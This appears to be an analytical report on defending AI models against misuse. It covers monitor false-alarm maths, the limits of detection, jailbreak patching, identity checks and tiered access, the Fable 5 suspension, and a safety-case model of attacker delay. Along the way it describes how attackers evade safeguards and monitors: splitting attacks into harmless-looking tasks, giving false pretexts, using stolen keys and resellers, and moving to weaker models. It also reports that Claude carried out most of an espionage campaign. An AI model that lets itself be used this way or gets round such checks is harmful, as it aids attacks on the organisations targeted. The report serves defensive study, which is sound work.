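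Suppose a harmless group that looks exactly like the attackers appears in a share *π* of weeks. A monitor that catches the attackers with probability *d* will also flag the harmless group with probability *d*, so its false-alarm rate is at least *π* × *d*. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks, *d* can't exceed *α* ÷ *π*. For example, if a lookalike group appears in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, it has at most a 10% chance of catching the attackers in a given week, however good its software is.

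A campaign that differs even slightly from ordinary groups becomes detectable over time. The best possible test needs about ln(1/*α*) ÷ *D* weeks on average, where *α* is the tolerated false-alarm rate and *D* measures how much evidence each week adds. If *α* is 1%, ln(1/*α*) is about 4.6, so a campaign with a *D* of 0.5 would take about nine weeks to detect. That might be soon enough to stop a company that needs months of data, but someone looking for a single jailbreak could have finished by then.

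False-alarm rates set in development may not hold in use either. The paper's seven detectors were tuned to a 1% false-alarm rate. On new data, only one stayed below that, at 0.7%, and the other six ranged from 2.9% to 11.6%.

### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Serious attackers are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags honest users. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and the monitor flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of honest users. Out of 100,000 accounts, it flags on average 0.9 attackers and about 100 honest users, so about one flagged account in 112 belongs to an attacker.

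The share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers is *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of attackers among all accounts, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the table, *b* stays at one in 100,000 and *d* at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Honest users flagged per 100,000 accounts | Flagged accounts that belong to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
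| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

Detecting every attacker instead of 90% would improve the second row only to 1 in 101. Cutting false alarms helps far more.

In this example, a provider with 10 million accounts would have about 10,090 flagged accounts to review. At ten minutes per account, staff would spend nearly 1,700 hours to find 90 attackers. Banning every flagged account would be quicker, but it would punish about 10,000 honest customers.

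A second check can narrow the list. If it flags 90% of the attackers on the list and 1% of the honest users on it, nearly half of the accounts that fail both checks belong to attackers, though the provider now misses 19% of attackers instead of 10%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If one classifier flags a security researcher's legitimate work as an attack, the next may well do the same.

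The false-alarm rates in published tests are much higher than 0.1%. At 1.47% per conversation, an honest customer would have about an even chance of at least one wrong refusal in 50 conversations, if the errors were independent. A customer can tolerate one wrongly refused request, but a provider could hardly justify banning someone because of one flagged conversation.

Anthropic's ban figures aren't enough to calculate its false-alarm rate. From January to June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals (up from 3% in the previous six months) and 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans. Many people never appeal, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many honest users its monitors flagged but didn't ban. Most of the bans presumably concern offences far more common than attempts to build a weapon, so the base rate is higher and a smaller share of them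 are errors than would be the case for weapons-related bans.

### Traffic the provider can't separate or read

Pooled reseller accounts are hard to monitor. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Grouping requests by similarity might separate this customer's from the rest, but the provider still wouldn't know who he was.

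When an attacker uses a stolen key, their requests are mixed with those of the honest company that owns it. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended his traffic with the owners'. An unusual request might be much easier to spot in a small company's routine work than in the traffic of a business with thousands of users.

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the service doesn't store their prompts or outputs. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back later to read the conversations or compare them with new ones. A group platform for biologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, after its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application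 to alter the chikungunya virus. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The same platform sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, so neither company would have the whole project in its logs. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers affected. Sharing findings is slower than monitoring but may be the only way to reconstruct the whole project.

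Evidence can also be split between a developer and its cloud partners. A customer who buys access to a model through a cloud company may have a contract and payment record only with that company. Unless the two companies share data, the developer may lack the records it needs to link accounts, and the cloud company may not know which requests resemble an attack on another platform.

There are good reasons to keep less data. Batch-level monitoring stores honest people's conversations and compares them with other people's, and the logs can contain secrets. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude without telling those users. The forwarded material included working passwords for a Russian government database and camera surveillance of one person in China. These people hadn't agreed to let Anthropic read any of it.

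Anthropic argues that providers need basic data retention to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. Its cases support the narrower point that investigators can't reconstruct a slow, harmless-looking project without records. They don't show how long a provider has to keep them, or whether suspicion scores and account data would be enough without the full text.

### Detection after the harm

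A monitor may identify an attack correctly but too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The best monitors separated decomposition attacks from harmless work with an AUC of 0.95. But all of the monitors did poorly on decomposition attacks when a first alarm counted only if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it completed the attack.

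In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and posts the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A standard test would count an alarm at either message 1 or message 71 as a successful detection, even though the first would interrupt work that was still harmless and the second would come after the data had been sent.

The best-documented real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group told Claude that it was testing clients' defences, and its software split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that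 Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The volume of activity eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Over the ten days after the first detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and authorities.

Some accounts may have lasted only hours after that first detection, and others more than a week. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so the time from the first attack to detection is unknown. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions without saying how many happened before it noticed the group.

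Ten days is a long time compared with the speed of the attacks. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. A provider may have reason to wait before banning anyone, since the first ban warns the attackers while the provider is still looking for their other accounts. But the delay harms the victims. Criminals have since worked just as fast. In a 2026 breach reported by Anthropic, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Anthropic also reports that another intruder used a stolen AI key for about three weeks.

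Late detection can still end a campaign that would have continued for months, and victims who know about an intrusion can change their passwords. It helps much less if the attacker needed only one answer and already has it.

### Patching a detected jailbreak

Once a provider has found a new jailbreak, it can train its classifiers to block similar attempts. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed making this a main line of defence, because developers can't anticipate every jailbreak. The provider watches for new jailbreaks, collects a few examples, and has a model generate many similar prompts for training. Most of the defences in the paper's tests improved as they received more examples of real jailbreaks. The strongest defence also gained the most from extra generated examples.

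*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measured how quickly a filter can learn to block new types of jailbreak. LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, blocked as few as 12% of attacks when its training data didn't include that type of jailbreak. The paper's own filter first checks whether a prompt looks unlike its training data, and it identified 96% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks this way. It blocked all attacks of the new type after a median of two updates. LlamaGuard needed about twice as many updates with the same training method.

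Learning new jailbreaks can make a filter worse at its original task. After the updates, the new filter had an F1 score of 85% on familiar data, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The test used ten published jailbreak methods, several of them well known, and counted updates instead of hours. A provider also has to notice the jailbreak, check the new filter for false alarms and install it, which may take longer than training it.

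Patching does little against a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret and that triggers no flags. A patch also has to cover rewordings, or the finder can change the prompt slightly and keep using it.

Attackers may respond to a patch by switching to another model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up when stronger safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu encountered Anthropic's biology classifiers and switched to two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Those models answered for several weeks, though Anthropic estimates they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

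## What do identity checks and tiered access add?

A monitor that reads everything a customer sends may still be unable to tell whether he means harm. Suppose someone gives a model some open-source code and asks it to find a flaw and prove it is real. He could be the programmer who maintains the code or someone who wants to break into the companies that use it. Both need the same answer and have good reason to ask for it in the same words.

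Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a safeguard based only on text will always make mistakes with dual-use requests. A strict safeguard turns away biologists and security staff who have good reasons to ask, while a lenient one helps some attackers. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, which is ordinary immunology but could also be one part of a decomposition attack by someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system.

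A provider can't rely on users' stated reasons, because users can lie. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign told Claude that they were testing their clients' defences. The provider needs information about users that they can't simply type in. It can get some from a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity or institution before they get access. It can then offer tiered access, which gives verified users capabilities or looser safeguards that the public doesn't get.

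### Matching answers to permissions

Wybitul proposes a system that would work roughly as follows.

1. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the verification that each one requires.
2. When the model answers a question, a classifier decides whether the answer belongs to one of these categories.
3. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the right verification.
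4. A verified user gets the answer, and the system logs it. An unverified user gets a refusal that explains which verification is missing.
5. If the classifier is unsure, the model continues, and the provider keeps a fuller log for later review.

Wybitul suggests starting with one high-risk category covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and hacking beyond the basic textbooks. To get access, a user would need a working email address at an institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. Outside companies that already verify identities would run the checks. Most questions would need no verification, and the model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

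This makes classification easier, because the classifier only has to identify the subject of an answer and no longer has to predict what the user will do with it. A false story about the user's purpose shouldn't help a jailbreaker much, since it doesn't change the subject of the answer.

Wybitul also expects the system to prevent unverified users from carrying out decomposition attacks. It would do so only if the parts of the attack fell into a restricted category. The Las Vegas bomber reportedly asked about fireworks law and the speed of ammunition, which fall outside a category like advanced chemistry. If the provider widened the categories to include such questions, it would have to verify a large share of its ordinary users.

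The classifier could be part of the model. Under Wybitul's plan, a small module would learn only from examples in one risk category. A gate would open whenever the model needed that module, triggering the permission check. This would avoid relying on a filter that is less capable than the model it monitors. Wybitul acknowledges that the underlying technique has shown promise only in smaller models. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't fully support the claim in its title.

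### A separate model for dangerous biology

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes putting dangerous knowledge in a separate model. Redwood wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models, and assumed that jailbreaks would keep working.

The developer would first remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data and confirm that the model had little knowledge of the subject. Someone who jailbroke the main model would then get poor advice on biology. Scientists who needed a model trained on biology would use a separate endpoint, an interface with its own model and rules. They would have to submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which would discourage unnecessary use and help pay for monitoring.

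Several different monitors would check the traffic. Some might check only the question, and others only the answer or a reworded version, which would make it harder to find one input that gets past them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. If they found an attempt at bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and refer them to the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak, and might sue them.

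Redwood argues that even a weak monitor could work, because an attacker would need many answers. If the monitor catches each harmful query with probability *q*, and the attacker needs *n* queries, the chance of catching the attacker by the last query is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. In Redwood's example, *q* is 5% and *n* is 100, so the chance is 99.4%. The other values in the table use the same formula.

| Queries needed | Chance of catching him if *q* is 5% | Chance of catching him if *q* is 1% |
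|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to continue after being detected. In Redwood's example, the monitor would flag about five of the attacker's 100 queries on average. If he could open a new account after each ban, he would need about six accounts, which would cost him a few dollars. With a passport required for every account, he would need about six passports, and the FBI might be looking for him after the first detection.

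The formula assumes that each query has an independent chance of detection. An attacker who finds wording that gets past all the monitors could reuse it, and further queries would then hardly raise the chance of catching him. Redwood hopes that a few bans would stop him before he found such wording. It would test this by having biologists and jailbreaking experts practise on a mock-up built from open models, then try about 50 harmful queries on the real system.

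Redwood also considers the case where hundreds of people try. With 200 independent attackers and a 99.4% chance of catching each, about one would succeed on average. Redwood proposes shutting the endpoint or considerably strengthening the monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open. Its assumption that an attacker needs at least hundreds of queries is open to more doubt. Redwood accepts that its argument would be weaker if between one and 30 very good answers were enough. Models have improved a great deal since Redwood wrote this, and a better model may give the same help in fewer queries.

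For hacking, Redwood doesn't think a separate endpoint would be practical, because a model that is good at programming will also contain a lot of knowledge about breaking into software. But Redwood thinks the provider can tolerate more failures than in biology. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Redwood guesses that keeping the damage below $100 million might require letting no more than 100,000 harmful queries through, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many. Redwood made that guess before models could find and exploit flaws largely by themselves.

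### What a KYC check can do

A KYC check can keep unqualified people out, make bans last, and deter people who don't want the police to trace them. These effects depend on different things, so a check may achieve one without the others.

How many people an access check keeps out depends on what it requires. A passport shows who someone is, but most people who might misuse a model have one, so requiring it excludes few of them. Requiring an institution's approval excludes far more people, including honest ones. It also gives attackers a reason to pose as members of an institution, and fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's route for educational accounts.

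The effect on bans may be larger. In the earlier worked example, an automated search for a jailbreak used 33,000 accounts at $1 each. If the attacker instead had to pay a different person $100 to pass an identity check for each account, the search would cost $3.3 million, and he would have to find 33,000 willing people. An expert working by hand would need 20 accounts and pay $2,000. The $100 is an assumption, but any realistic price would add the most to the cost of the automated search. The attacker can avoid these costs if he can search for the jailbreak on a public version of the model that doesn't require verification.

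Deterrence works on people who have something to lose and live where the police will act. It does little against a state's hackers, but it may strongly deter an employee who is curious about what a model will output, because he knows that his name is in the log.

An attacker who expects a check can try to use someone else's identity or account. The table compares these cases with that of a stranger who signs up honestly.

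| Who is using the model? | Does the check keep him out? | Does a ban last? | Does traceability deter him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger in his own name | Only if he doesn't qualify | Yes | Yes, if the police can reach him |
| Someone with a borrowed identity | No | Until he borrows another | A little, since the lender may name him |
| Someone in a compromised verified account | No | Until he compromises another | Very little |
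| A verified insider | No | Yes, if his employer identifies him | Yes, more than the others |

In the last three rows, the attacker has a valid verification or can use someone else's. The check can still make a replacement account more expensive. Someone who lends his passport for money can probably do so only once per provider, and he risks an investigation. Account thieves face no such limit, and a verified account is worth more to them than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser.

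Insiders are harder to assess because providers often verify an organisation and let it choose the users. The developer may then know which company holds an account but not who is using it. The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's employee shows how this arrangement can fail.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, an arrangement quite unlike Redwood's. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers that detect questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When a classifier triggers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards, went to the selected organisations in Project Glasswing that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of biologists use the model with the biology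 safeguards lifted and the hacking ones in place.

This let everyone use Anthropic's strongest model for most work. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although the share must have been much higher for security staff and biologists. But the public version, Fable 5, had the same underlying abilities as the restricted Mythos 5, so someone who fully jailbroke it would get those abilities without passing an identity check. In Redwood's design, a jailbroken public model would still know little biology.

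Anthropic therefore depended on the classifiers. Before the launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

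Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of its safeguards. They had access to the model like any other customer, and Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud and owns part of the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

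Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat.

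The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

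Knowing who its customers were wouldn't have been enough for Anthropic to comply in any other way. A company that buys API access may pass every check and still have engineers from a dozen countries and users from many more. Anthropic had to suspend even Mythos 5, which was available only to organisations it had chosen. A passport check like Redwood's would have recorded the nationality of individual customers, so some Americans could perhaps have kept their access. To do the same for business customers, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every employee and every user of their products.

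### How serious was the jailbreak?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic already barred customers in China, but it said Chinese companies had used false accounts to get around the ban. Officials therefore had good reason to doubt that such a restriction would keep everyone out. A rule against foreign nationals would face the same problem if Anthropic enforced it only at sign-up.

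Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Administration officials also claimed, according to Fox Business, that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

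Anthropic disputed the severity from the start, describing the flaws as minor, simple and already known. It later gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the jailbreak that he couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

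Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about the results in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers might have got more out of Fable 5 with harder tasks. Using the same technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do would test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, considers both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with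 the claim that a workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Both statements come from Anthropic, though.

The government has given less evidence for its side. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said the order didn't need review by other departments. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't normally cover remote use of a model, so it is unclear whether the order was lawful.

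### What changed before access returned

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, approving access for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

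Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

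Lutnick cited the "diversion risks now presented" by the models as the reason for the withdrawal, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He didn't concede that the June order had been a mistake. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, as well as staff to help with testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

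When Fable 5 returned, neither company had to verify any more of its users. The settlement relied on a better classifier, which made harmless work harder for programmers. The most obvious way to help some of them was to verify them.

### OpenAI's trusted access

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders at several companies had been getting high refusal rates as AI developers tried to keep criminals from getting the same help.

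OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It reduced refusals for individuals who passed automated identity checks, and gave a few organisations more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained further for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview.

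In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The company had just delayed GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The table shows what OpenAI offered each group at the end of November 2026.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
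| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is only for organisations. OpenAI loosened the rules for Astra during November. About ten days earlier, Blue users always faced standard safeguards on it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red. OpenAI seems to start its strongest models under strict rules and relax those rules later. Redwood's plan for responding to observed misuse would allow this, but the help pages don't explain the change.

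OpenAI tightened its rules for individuals during the same autumn. It now requires a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to sign in. Existing users had to meet these requirements by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. Enrolling also turns off sign-in by password or text-message code, so stealing a verified user's password, one of the easier ways around an identity check, no longer works. Someone who controls a verified user's computer while the user is signed in might still get access.

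OpenAI relies on other measures inside organisations, where software often signs in with an API key. The setting that reduces refusals is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on for particular people or projects. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell Daybreak or use it in products for their own customers. Someone who stole the key from a company's public chatbot should therefore still face the standard safeguards. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key would not work from the thief's own computer.

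These rules limit who can reach the looser safeguards, but an approved employee can still misuse them. OpenAI requires customers to test only systems they own or have permission to test. It usually can't confirm that permission from a conversation, so it relies on the customer's word, the logs and knowing whom to hold responsible.

Anthropic took a similar approach. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 6 October that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have three tiers and that Glasswing's members would move into one of them. The programme gives approved security teams looser safeguards on several models. By late November, *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a second programme, for life scientists. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 again shared an underlying model, so a universal jailbreak of the public version would still make verification unnecessary.

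### Who loses out

Verification excludes people who can't prove they qualify. A self-taught security researcher with no employer can't get Daybreak Red through the normal process, even if he is better at finding flaws than many people who are approved. Besides identity, OpenAI considers how much an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity in general. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without approval may have to compete with rivals that have it.

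A small hospital is unlikely to have staff who could use such a model even with approval. Anthropic's answer, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, is to put Mythos into security products that defenders already use. The supplier then passes the checks, and the hospital benefits without having access itself. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to work on a problem that no commercial product addresses.

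Whole countries can also lose access. In June, Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with a handful of Indian organisations but hadn't yet given it to any of them, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Glasswing had by then added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. The June order cut off all the foreign organisations, and American ones regained access to Mythos 5 first. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were testing. Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call".

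This kind of exclusion also leaves the excluding country more exposed to software flaws. An American company may run code that a volunteer in Germany or India maintains. If that volunteer can't use the best tools to find flaws in that code, the American company is less safe too.

Honest users bear most of the privacy loss from identity checks. They have to give identity documents to a provider or its contractor, which could lose them in a breach, and the provider can then link their real names to everything they ask. Redwood suggests that people should stop expecting queries to powerful models to be private, and treat them like emails to a contractor. That may be reasonable for a biologist who chooses to use a special endpoint, but it is a lot to ask of everyone who uses a general model for programming.

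Some businesses can't accept data retention, and Anthropic has admitted that its 30-day retention rule creates real problems with customers. It is preparing a system that would run automated checks on conversations stored on the customer's own computers. Until that is ready, eligible security customers who already had zero data retention may keep it for Mythos 5.2. Knowing who someone is deters misuse much less without a record of what they did. Anthropic knows who these customers are, but if one of their employees misuses the model, investigators may have no stored conversations to read.

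Customers who dislike the checks can go elsewhere. Bracy cites reporting by *Wired* that dozens of European governments, companies and organisations have left or plan to leave large American technology firms because they fear a "kill switch". Most have reasons unrelated to KYC, but asking for passports is unlikely to persuade them to stay. When honest customers leave, the provider loses money, and attackers may benefit from the better models that competitors build with those customers' money.

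Attackers can also switch providers, and they need only one competent provider that doesn't check identities. A strict provider can therefore keep its own model out of an attack without preventing the attack. Shortly before launching Fable 5, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. If a model that is a few months behind is good enough, attackers can also use an open-weight one.

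Wybitul thinks the industry may need outside coordination to adopt access controls, because the first provider to introduce them would annoy its users while its competitors did not. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage among the providers it covered, but it would also make a wrongful rejection more serious, since a researcher turned away by one company could no longer try another.

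## How should a risk assessment count access controls?

Classifiers, bans and identity checks all slow attackers down. Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether these measures slow attackers down enough. That judgment is hard if one team reports hours of red-teaming, another reports the share of prompts a classifier blocks, and nobody has estimated how long a banned user needs to get a new account.

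Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, convert all of this into time and then into risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer protects it with refusal training, classifiers, KYC checks, bans, a bounty for jailbreaks and daily patches. The developer must then show that the expected harm stays below a set threshold.

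### Testing jailbreaks and bans separately

The developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests, which the testers can attempt in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had gotten the assistant to fulfill after a given time.

Real bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic, so the developer bans nobody in the main evaluation. Instead, it tells a tester when he would have lost his account and adds a penalty to his recorded time. The penalty lowers his result and therefore his bonus, so he still has a reason to avoid bans.

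A second red team tries to get past the KYC check to work out how large the penalty should be. The developer has to repeat this ban evaluation only when it changes the check. But hired testers can't legally take over a real customer's account, so experts have to estimate how long illegal methods like this would take.

### From time to risk

Clymer and colleagues use *Q* for the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day if the assistant had no safeguards. The number of requests he has made so far is *r*, and *E*(*r*) is the total time he has spent getting past the safeguards for those requests. Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, and the attacker is then exactly as far along as he would have been without them:

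*p_post*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p_pre*(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p_pre*(*t*) is his chance of success after *t* days with the unprotected assistant, and *p_post*(*t*) is his chance with the protected one.

To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, he needs 20 days. If jailbreaking adds half a day per request, the total rises to 70 days. If the provider also bans him ten times and he needs three days to replace each account, the total rises to 100 days.

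If he can get a stolen account in 0.2 days, or about five hours, the ten bans delay him by two days instead of 30, and the total falls to 72 days. If someone also gives him a jailbreak that works every time and triggers no flags, he needs about 20 days, the same as if there were no classifiers or bans. He no longer has to search for a jailbreak, and the provider has no flags on which to base a ban.

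A longer delay reduces risk only if some attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected annual damage as *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this with *p_post* and again with *p_none*, the chance of success if the assistant didn't exist. The difference is the assistant's uplift. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant contains *p_pre*, apparently by mistake, since that would give the risk from an unprotected assistant.)

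To continue the example, suppose half of the remaining attackers give up every 35 days, and anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 10% chance of success. Without the assistant, an attacker would need 140 days to have the same chance.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Successes per 1,000 attackers | Extra successes due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 140 | 6% | 6 | None |
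| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 67% | 67 | 61 |
| Classifiers but no bans | 70 | 25% | 25 | 19 |
| Classifiers and bans, three days per ban | 100 | 14% | 14 | 8 |
| Classifiers and bans, 0.2 days per ban | 72 | 24% | 24 | 18 |
| Shared jailbreak that triggers no flags | About 20 | 67% | 67 | 61 |

A developer that assumes each ban delays an attacker by three days would report eight extra successes per 1,000 attackers. If attackers can get stolen accounts within hours, the true figure is 18. The result depends heavily on the length of this delay, which is the one number testers can't legally measure.

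The developer also has to treat *E*(*r*) as a range of possible times. Suppose half of the attackers find an easy jailbreak and lose no time, while the other half lose 100 days. The average delay is 50 days, the same as in the row for classifiers without bans. But there would be about 38 successes per 1,000 attackers instead of 25, because most of the attackers who lost no time would finish. An assessment based on the average tester would underestimate the number of successes.

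### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This definition excludes the state-sponsored group behind the GTG-1002 spying campaign and criminal businesses that can spread the cost of a jailbreak over many customers. A developer could meet its threshold for novices without learning much about how well its safeguards work against these groups.

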